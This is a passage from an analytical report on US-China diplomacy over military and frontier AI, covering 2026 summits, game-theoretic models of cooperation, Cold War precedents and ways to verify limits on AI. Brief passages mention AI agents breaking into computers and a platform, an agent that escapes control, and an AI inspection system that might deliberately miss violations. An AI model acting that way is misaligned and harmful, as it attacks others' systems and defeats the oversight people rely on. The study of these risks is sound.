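The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits cover a wider range of uses than the Geneva talks, including intelligence analysis and advice to commanders, but they have produced only voluntary principles. The United States and China both endorsed the first text, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit endorsed that text. The United States also started its own voluntary declaration on military AI in 2023. More than 50 countries joined, but China and Russia did not.

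At the summit in Spain, the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves if their adversaries would not. The attendance figures fit this explanation. Support for the texts has fallen as armies have found more uses for AI, and the two countries with the most to give up have left.

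### From a nuclear statement to an AI dialogue

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than in these larger groups. In 2024, American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI risks, in Geneva, but it produced no significant results. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

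Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote in Mint that even this took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials, he writes, tend to distrust American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China had to differ openly with a close partner. Sullivan thought the statement was important because it showed that the two governments could manage a danger together while competing.

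The statement created no way to check what either country's nuclear forces were doing. It also left open how much an AI system could influence the human who decides, so a decision by a president with six minutes to act on a computer's warning of an attack would still comply.

Talks resumed under Trump. During his visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI, South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first meeting in September, during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

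That arrangement gives the dialogue senior leaders who already meet often. But it also exposes the dialogue to quarrels over tariffs, which could disrupt it, and puts economic officials in charge of a subject with large military consequences. The two armed forces have their own crisis talks. They met in Washington on November 2 and 3, and their navies met in Shanghai that month to discuss safety at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

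### What Washington and Beijing published in September

Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days after the first dialogue. The White House published its summary of the results on September 25, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Their passages on AI differ only slightly in wording.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
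|---|---|---|
| **Name of the technology** | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| **The dialogue** | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed on its "establishment" |
| **Its purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incidents** | Agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" | The same |

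The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese government kept using "AI". The wording matters for any future agreement, because a promise about "super intelligence" could cover today's chatbots or only a machine that nobody has built.

China's account of the leaders' meeting also included a statement that "AI must be kept under human control". Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to develop and manage AI for good. The shared text covers only a willingness to talk, which is all the two positions have in common.

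The US and Chinese governments also did not say what would count as an incident. It was unclear, too, what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Hundreds of agents built on OpenAI models had recently done something similar to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

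Triolo adds that the governments can pass on only the warnings they receive, so each would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. The agreement therefore depends on domestic reporting rules, but it does not require either government to adopt them.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the arrangement has no verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's AI development. She classifies it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that can reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons.

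### The meeting in Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent described a fuller agenda for the dialogue, in which he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

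Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced on television that they had reached an understanding about military AI. He put it in three different ways, as quoted by Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

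These versions would allow very different things. If a general approves an attack by 500 drones that then choose their own targets, the last version permits it because a human was involved in launching the operation. The first version might not, because the drones make hundreds of military decisions on their own. Such drones are also the kind of weapon under discussion in Geneva, where American diplomats were opposing binding rules that same week.

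The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives Bessent's account alongside that of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention any limits on military systems.

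There is no sign that China has denied Bessent's account, but a Chinese commander checking what the country had promised would find only a general phrase about human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The 2024 statement covered a narrower subject, but both sides had agreed on its wording.

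It is also unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place. The two governments had set it for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri's commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as planned. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. They may have met quietly or postponed it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

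### Why governments refuse more

The American government objects in principle to outside authority over AI. Trump told the leaders of Pacific countries in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI.

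After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but that he would not accept regulation "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". These positions are compatible if he means rules that the two governments choose for themselves and can abandon. His positions exclude a body that could overrule an American president.

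Bessent's second reason was the rivalry with China. He called Chinese models dangerous and said that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier ("We must stay ahead") because they were the country's best defense against those models. On this view, a rule that limited both countries equally would be unacceptable because it would also limit that defense.

Chinese officials support international governance more readily, but want governments to stay in charge of it. In September 2026 the foreign ministry called for a fair system with the UN at its center, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). China has influence at the UN through its Security Council veto and ties with developing countries. In its 2023 proposal for AI governance, China also told countries to respect one another's sovereignty. Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices",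 so Chinese leaders have reason to see a strict limit on frontier AI as a way to keep latecomers behind.

Prominent Chinese advisers reject a general slowdown for a similar reason. In December 2026 Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, argued that development matters more than anything else and that regulators should focus on whether systems are reliable. He would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said scientific evidence and the market should set the pace, rather than powerful people with interests of their own. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that they were responding to essays by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Their remarks are not official policy, but they fit what the government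 has said.

India wants access to advanced models and prefers flexible rules to strict, uniform ones. Many of the governments that favor a binding treaty on autonomous weapons do not expect to lead in making them, so they would give up less under a ban than the United States or Russia would. This helps explain why most governments can want a treaty that the states with the strongest armies will not accept, though it does not make the arguments for a treaty wrong.

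Gong suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory reporting of incidents. Governments write worldwide aviation standards together through a UN agency. Each government enforces the standards in its own country and can depart from them if it notifies the agency. The treaty behind the system, signed in Chicago in 1944, does not apply to military aircraft.

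## What can institutions change while states stay sovereign?

Governments run civil aviation safely without any authority above them, but they have far more reason to cheat on weapons limits than on air traffic rules. Scholars known as institutionalists argue that international rules can still help rivals cooperate. The best known are the American political scientists Robert Keohane, Robert Axelrod and Lisa Martin.

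By an institution they mean a set of rules that states agree on, usually with an organization to run it. Bull used the word more broadly, to include even war. Institutionalists accept that states look after themselves and that nobody can enforce agreements from above. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, expect cooperation only where governments have something to gain from it. In those cases, an institution can help in four ways:

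- It can supply information, so that each government learns sooner whether the others are keeping their promises.
- It can lengthen the future. Regular meetings give governments a reason to expect more dealings with each other, and so more to lose by cheating now.
- It can link issues, so that a state that cheats on one agreement also puts others at risk.
- It can define a breach, so that governments don't mistake permitted behavior for cheating, or excuse cheating as permitted.

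Information matters most to the security dilemma. Posen's rule that states must assume the worst applies when they do not know what others are doing. Keohane and Martin argue that a government with better information can often safely adopt a less extreme policy.

### Agreements without an enforcer

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, Arland and Bressia both arm. Jervis noted that this doesn't have to happen if they expect to keep playing. Axelrod studied the repeated game by holding a tournament between computer programs submitted by researchers. The winner, tit-for-tat, was one of the simplest. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

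Suppose the two countries agree to show restraint. In each round, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country and mutual arming is worth 2, while a country that cheats alone gets 5. Each government multiplies the value of the next round by *δ*, the round after by *δ*², and so on. A low *δ* can mean that leaders are impatient or that they think the game may soon end. If Bressia cheats, Arland fails to notice for *k* rounds and then arms permanently.

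Cheating earns Bressia 1 extra in each of the first *k* rounds, because it gets 5 instead of 4. In every later round it loses 2, because it gets 2 instead of 4. Weighted by *δ*, the gains add up to (1 − *δ*^*k*)/(1 − *δ*) and the losses to 2*δ*^*k*/(1 − *δ*). Bressia does at least as well by keeping the agreement if 1 − *δ*^*k* ≤ 2*δ*^*k*, which simplifies to

*δ*^*k* ≥ 1/3.

The agreement survives a delay of ten rounds when *δ* is 0.9, since 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35, but only three rounds when *δ* is 0.7. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) derives a more general version of this condition. Agreements are easier to keep when states value the future, detect cheating quickly, gain little from it, and would suffer badly if cooperation ended.

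An institution can change several of these numbers. At a *δ* of 0.7, inspectors who cut the delay from five rounds to three would make an unworkable agreement workable. Linking the agreement to other issues, such as trade, can also help. If Bressia also lost trade worth 2 a round once Arland discovered the cheating, the threshold would fall from 1/3 to 1/5. The agreement could then survive a delay of up to fifteen rounds at a *δ* of 0.9, and up to four at 0.7. But cutting off trade would hurt Arland too, so the threat deters Bressia only if it believes Arland would carry it out.

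Defining a breach matters because governments can be wrong about cheating. If Arland has a 5 percent chance each round of seeing a violation that didn't happen, and responds by arming forever, the agreement will last about 20 rounds on average even if neither side cheats. Clear rules make such mistakes rarer. A milder punishment could also let the agreement recover from them, though it would deter cheating less.

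Compliance can depend on the kind of rule, as Ronald Mitchell found in research on oil pollution at sea that Keohane and Martin cite. Rules about the tanks a ship had to carry greatly reduced the oil that crews dumped on purpose. Inspectors can check a tank in port more easily than they can catch a ship emptying it in mid-ocean.

### When one lead would decide everything

The calculation assumes that Arland can still retaliate when it finds out. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argues that this is often false in military affairs. A country that loses money in a trade dispute can impose tariffs the next year, but one that loses a war may have no later chance to retaliate. He describes this danger with a phrase from the political scientist Charles Lipson, "swift, decisive defection."

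To see how much this matters, suppose that cheating has a probability *q* of giving Bressia an unbeatable lead before Arland notices. If that happens, Bressia keeps its payoff of 5 in every later round. Otherwise Arland retaliates as before. The agreement now holds only if

*δ*^*k*(1 − *q*) ≥ 1/3.

The table shows the longest delay in detection, in rounds, that the agreement can survive.

| Weight on the next round (*δ*) | No chance of an unbeatable lead | 20 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 67 percent chance |
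|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.95** | 21 | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| **0.9** | 10 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| **0.7** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **0.5** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Once *q*, the chance of an unbeatable lead, reaches two-thirds, patience no longer helps cooperation, because a government that cares more about the future also cares more about winning permanently. The table's assumptions favor cooperation, since permanent victory is worth only 5 a round and *q* stays fixed, although a longer delay would probably raise it.

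Superintelligence could damage an agreement in both ways. A secret project might produce a lead that nobody could overcome, which raises *q*. As a breakthrough approaches, states can also expect fewer future rounds, as in RAND's repeated game. If each round has a 30 percent chance of a breakthrough that ends the game, *δ* cannot exceed 0.7, however patient the leaders are.

These results do not apply equally to every use of AI. A government that discovers a rival's secret drone program can usually still build its own drones. Jervis thought cooperation was easiest when a state could survive being cheated but would be much worse off over time if cooperation collapsed. Institutions have a basis for promoting cooperation on uses of AI that meet both conditions.

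### Do institutions only reflect power?

Mearsheimer's broader objection is that powerful states write the rules to suit themselves and ignore rules that no longer suit them. He sees NATO as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and credits the balance of power, not the alliance's rules, with keeping the peace in Europe. On this view, rivals mostly agree to do what they would have done anyway.

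Some institutionalists answer that governments invest heavily in these bodies. Keohane and Martin ask why a rational state would commit money and prestige to organizations that change nothing. Ruggie (1995) adds that American policymakers after the Second World War had institutional aims as well as an interest in the balance of power, and pursued those aims through the United Nations, NATO and European unification despite realist opposition. But governments can waste money or build institutions for show, so these points prove only that leaders expected some benefit.

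NATO's survival after the Cold War is better evidence. In 1990 Mearsheimer thought that without a Soviet threat the United States was likely to leave Europe and the alliance might disintegrate. The Soviet Union broke up the next year, yet NATO took in new members and still exists. Keohane and Martin suggest looking for cases like this, in which the balance of power changes quickly but an institution does not. Still, fear of a Russian revival could explain part of NATO's survival, and because its members are friends, the case is weak evidence about agreements between enemies.

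The two sides also disagree about the Falklands War of 1982. After Argentina seized the islands, Britain persuaded its partners in the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, to impose economic sanctions. Several wanted to end the sanctions once the fighting began. Martin found that the Community's rules let Britain link the sanctions to a separate dispute over the budget and farm subsidies, and that Britain kept them going by making concessions in that dispute.

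Mearsheimer thinks the Falklands case proves little. He argues that the deal was easy because it threatened nobody's core interests, and that Britain could have arranged it without the Community. He notes that the United States also helped Britain, although it was not a member. Keohane and Martin reply that American support came only after war had broken out, that Japan at first refused, and that the sanctions provoked protests in some European countries. Their argument is stronger, but in this case an institution helped allies act against a third country, while the United States and China would need one to help them restrain themselves.

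Mearsheimer and his critics disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Keohane and Martin claim that institutions make a difference when power and interests are held equal, not that they can prevent war whatever the balance of power. This is plainly possible in the repeated game, because detecting cheating faster can save an agreement without changing either side's strength or goals.

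### Who gains more

A second realist objection is that states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with others. A deal that makes Arland richer may still worry its ministers if Bressia gains more and could turn the difference into weapons.

The repeated game shows how damaging this can be. Suppose each government subtracts a fraction *w* of its rival's payoff from its own, and that a state which shows restraint alone gets 0. The agreement then holds only if

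*δ*^*k* ≥ (1 + 4*w*)/(3 + 2*w*).

With *δ* at 0.9, an agreement that could survive ten rounds of undetected cheating when *w* is 0 could survive only five when *w* is 1/4, and two when *w* is 1/2. If *w* is 1, each government cares only about the difference between its payoff and the other's. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both worth 0 in that case, so the governments have no common interest for an institution to protect.

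Relative gains do not always matter this much. Robert Powell found that they matter less when war is so damaging that nobody expects to use force. Duncan Snidal found that they matter less when there are many states, because a country that falls behind one rival can join with others. Mearsheimer replies that both arguments rest on realist ideas about power and weapons, and that the nuclear-armed superpowers watched each other's gains closely throughout the Cold War. Snidal also accepted that relative gains can be important when only two states are involved. AI is close to that case because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

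Fearon argues that relative gains would not be a problem if two states could divide the benefits so that neither pulled ahead. He therefore treats relative gains as a commitment problem that arises only when the states cannot split the benefits evenly. Tit-for-tat may then fail because the state that has fallen behind can no longer punish its rival effectively.

Fearon also thinks scholars have sometimes mistaken ordinary hard bargaining for concern about relative gains. Michael Mastanduno studied American policy toward Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. He found that officials worried about Japan gaining more, but wrote that their immediate concern was economic well-being, not military security. An institution could ease some of these worries by publishing figures on each side's gains, as Keohane and Martin propose. In AI, though, such figures might confirm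 that one side was pulling ahead.

### The price of a long future

Two governments that would both benefit from an agreement still have to settle on its terms. Fearon argues that a long future makes an agreement easier to keep but can make it harder to reach, because governments that expect to live with the terms for decades have more reason to hold out for better ones.

In Fearon's model, two states choose between two agreements. Each prefers a different one, but both would rather have either than none. Each waits for the other to give in, and both lose out every day they go without a deal. In one example, a state's gain over having no agreement is 20 percent larger under the agreement it prefers than under the other. If leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year, the average delay is one year in the worst case. At 5 percent it is two years, and at 2 percent it is five.

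The model allows only two agreements, but real diplomats can compromise between them. Fearon acknowledges that this may shorten the delay, and that bargaining theory gives no clear answer for such cases. But he finds similar behavior in the early Cold War. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output forever, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles thought the arms race was costly but wanted to continue it until the Soviet Union offered better terms.

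Aschenbrenner reasons similarly when he proposes offering China a deal once American victory is certain. If Chinese leaders expect their own chip industry to catch up, they too have a reason to wait. Both governments could therefore sincerely want limits on AI and still go years without agreeing to any.

Institutions can put some pressure on governments that hold out. In world trade talks, failure became more embarrassing because a collapse seemed to endanger the whole trading system. When many countries negotiate, the others can also threaten to go ahead without a country that blocks a deal, as France and Germany did when talks with Britain over Europe's single market stalled. That threat would not work well on the United States or China, because limits on frontier AI would achieve little if either country stayed out.

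Fearon also warns against judging institutions by the treaties that exist. Governments seldom negotiate seriously over limits they doubt they can enforce, so few treaties have collapsed because of cheating. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. Washington and Moscow had talked for six years about banning all tests, but could not agree on inspections.

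### What Cold War confidence-building achieved

Rivals who cannot agree on limits may still agree on ways to avoid accidents and misunderstandings. These confidence-building measures mainly help supply information and define unacceptable behavior, two of the institutionalists' four tasks.

The Washington–Moscow hotline grew out of the Cuban missile crisis, when American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. Partly to save time, he announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles. The hotline opened in August 1963 as a pair of teleprinter links rather than a telephone line, because written messages gave leaders time to think and made translation mistakes less likely.

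The hotline's first serious test came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, American carriers sent aircraft to help. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain this to Soviet leaders, who might otherwise have thought the planes were going to attack Egypt. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel kept advancing into Syria, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

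The hotline also could not make anyone tell the truth. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used it to protest. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed its president.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was more ambitious because it regulated behavior. American and Soviet warships had collided on two consecutive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The agreement required crews to keep a safe distance and signal their intentions, and it barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Naval officers from the two countries met every year to review complaints.

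Dangerous encounters between the American and Soviet navies became less common after the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. Relations were also improving at the time, so the agreement may not fully explain the decline. But the navies kept up their annual reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other military contacts stopped. Both had a strong interest in the rules because either could lose a ship and its crew in an accident.

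The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or resolve disputes over what their ships were doing. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. Both crews knew what was happening, but they disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

American and Chinese forces have had similar arrangements since 1998, with less success. Chinese officers have objected that safety rules make it easier for American ships and aircraft to patrol near China, which they would rather discourage. Crisis lines also help only when both sides are willing to use them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

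### Confidence-building for AI

Lonergan judges the 2026 dialogue and incident channel by this modest standard. She says both governments want AI's military advantages, from faster intelligence analysis to better targeting, and worry about how it could affect decisions on nuclear weapons. Neither has to give up those advantages to adopt a confidence-building measure. Bessent said the incident channel was meant to increase transparency between the world's two leading AI powers.

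There is some common ground for such measures. Lonergan points to a 2021 paper in which the Chinese government acknowledged that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. But she adds that China sees AI as a danger to Communist Party rule as well. If an AI failure embarrassed the party, officials might prefer not to report it to Washington.

A government that reports an accident may reveal private information, such as a weakness in its own systems or how much it knows about its rival's. It could also falsely blame a deliberate cyberattack on an AI agent that had escaped control. As with the hotline, the report's value would depend on how much reason the other side had to believe it.

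Lonergan warns that AI differs from Cold War technologies in ways that create both new problems and new opportunities for confidence-building. One difference from 1972 that is already clear is that an AI incident may go unnoticed. When two ships nearly collided, both captains knew that it had happened and whose ships were involved. If an AI agent broke into a power grid, the country that owned the grid might not notice for months, and the country whose company built the agent might not know either.

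## Could states verify and enforce limits on each other's AI?

An agreement to limit AI would require each government to let a rival inspect its data centers, which hold secrets it has good reason to protect. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem has blocked most attempts at arms control. Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm. They could prove their compliance by admitting enough inspectors, but inspectors who can find a hidden weapon can also find the weak points in a country's defenses.

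### Why honest states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. In a simplified version of their model, Bressia has promised Arland not to build a certain weapon. Bressia would gain 6 by building it undetected and lose 4 if caught. If inspectors have a probability *p* of catching it, Bressia can expect no gain from cheating as long as 4*p* ≥ 6(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 0.6.

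Inspections also help Arland plan an attack. Suppose peace is worth 5 to Arland and an attack is worth 2 + 4*p*, where *p* is the chance that inspectors catch a violation, because more thorough inspections also reveal more targets. Arland will keep the peace only if *p* is at most 0.75, so an agreement can work if inspectors have between a 60 and a 75 percent chance of catching a violation. If inspections revealed more, and an attack were worth 2 + 6*p*, Arland would attack once *p* rose above 0.5, so no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

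Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a state was complying, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would get no bigger a head start than it would have had without a deal. This matters for superintelligence, where states would be tempted to cheat by the prospect of an unbeatable lead.

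The trade-off was severe for Iraq. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war.

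Between the world wars, governments limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could detect cheating without inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but British officials feared that they would also discover how few military supplies Britain had, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". AI is more like aircraft than battleships, because civilian systems can be turned to military use and inspections to check for this could reveal other secrets.

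### A treaty without inspections and a treaty with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons program. The program employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian medical research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin,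 admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

Without inspections, Soviet officials could also believe that the United States was still developing biological weapons, although it had ended its own program in 1969. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the main Soviet biological weapons organization, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too until he visited their former sites in 1991.

Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheaters.

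The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had much stronger verification. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Many of these missiles were on mobile launchers, so satellites could not reliably count them. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later realized they could not accept such inspections of their own sites, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets.

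In the second round, negotiators found a less dangerous method. American inspectors would watch one Soviet missile factory with a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had opposed inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect the country. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

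The design of the inspections had changed between the two rounds, but Gorbachev had also come to power, and he wanted an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the general point that rivals must be open to a deal before the technical problems of verification matter. Good verification also cannot make an agreement last. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

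### What inspectors could learn in a data center

Inspectors in an AI data center might see secrets such as a company's algorithms, its training data, and how its customers and the armed forces use its models. The most valuable secrets are the model weights. Unlike a missile inspector, who cannot take the missile home, an inspector who copied the weights would have the model itself.

The trade-off is more severe for some stages of AI development than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare two nuclear bans. Inspectors could check a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs by visiting a few large plants. To check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they would have to search many military bases for small, easily disguised work. Training a frontier model is more like producing the material, because it takes a large, conspicuous facility weeks or months, while adapting a finished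 model for war is more like building the bomb. An agreement on very large training runs would therefore be easier to verify than one on military uses of AI.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about a ban on superintelligence for a similar reason. They expect that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of a secret government project, but the companies now trying to build superintelligence also sell AI services, and they use the same kinds of chips and buildings for both.

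Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest that the leading states and companies try to make military AI recognizable instead of limiting AI. These states and companies would form a "cartel" that required military systems to use distinct hardware or carry markings that others could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. This could help governments that want others to recognize their weapons, but a government hiding a weapon would leave off the marking.

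### Five ways to check

Each of the main methods would detect a different kind of cheating.

| Method | What it could detect | What it would reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registers** | Missing or smuggled chips | How much compute a country has, and where | Companies can track sales and check some chips' locations, but rivals share no register |
| **Satellite and power monitoring** | Large new data centers and their approximate capacity | Little that a rival cannot already see | In use |
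| **On-site inspection** | Undeclared chips and false statements about a site | Its layout and security, and possibly code or weights | Visits are possible now, but ways to protect secrets during them are still experimental |
| **Checks on declared training runs** | False records of a run's size or purpose | Possibly code and training data | Mostly research |
| **Whistleblowers** | Secret projects and false records | Whatever the person knows | Some countries protect them, but not when they report to a rival |

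**Chip registers** would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories and add location features to chips, mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and rogue states. Rivals could use the same tools to check each other.

A country that buys chips may fear features that reveal their location. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for chips to be tracked, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden functions that could locate them or shut them down. Nvidia denied that they did. A chip register also has to be nearly complete. If a country had a million advanced chips and hid 2 percent of them, those 20,000 chips could carry out 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in a 2023 American executive order, in about five months.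 This assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip.

**Satellites** can find large data centers by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A site that draws 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 chips of the same type, enough to complete 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. But a data center that could train a model might be used only to answer customers' questions. Training sometimes causes recognizable swings in power use, because thousands of chips pause and restart together, but operators can smooth these out. Satellites were good enough to verify the first limits on American and Soviet nuclear missiles, in 1972, because missiles in fixed silos had no everyday civilian use.

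**On-site inspectors** could count chips and check the wiring and records against the owner's declarations. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest protecting secrets by having an AI system examine code and commands inside the building and report only whether the site was complying, though they call the idea speculative. This resembles the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. Rendall and colleagues also say AGI might help monitor arms control agreements. Both governments would need to be sure that such a system could not leak secrets or deliberately miss violations, which is difficult if one of them built it. A neutral organization would face the same suspicion, given what the CIA did in Iraq.

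Inspections may require trust that rivals lack. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of how the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. The more complex the safety technology, the more trust the countries needed, because sharing it risked exposing sensitive information.

**Checks on declared training runs** would test whether a developer's records were true. The developer would save its work at regular intervals, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on trusted chips. If 5 percent of the record were false and inspectors could recognize any false part they repeated, checking 50 parts would catch the fraud about 92 percent of the time. Even honest training gives slightly different results when repeated, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference was suspicious. They would also need access to the code and data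 or a secure place to use them. These checks can't find undeclared runs, so they depend on a good chip register.

**Whistleblowers** could report what technical methods miss. Pasechnik's defection exposed the Soviet biological program, and Iraq's concealed weapons work came to light when Saddam's son-in-law defected. Training a frontier model takes many skilled people, any of whom might talk. California passed a law in 2025 that protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it does not cover reports to a foreign government. An engineer who told a rival country about a secret project could go to prison for spying. A treaty could require both countries to protect people who report violations, though people under an authoritarian government might not trust that promise.

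Together, these methods would make a large project hard to hide, especially if it needed a new data center. They would be much less likely to catch a government that retrained an existing model for military use on a few hundred chips.

### When less compute is enough

Most plans for limiting advanced AI focus on compute because chips and power stations are easier to find than ideas. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance had been halving about every eight months.

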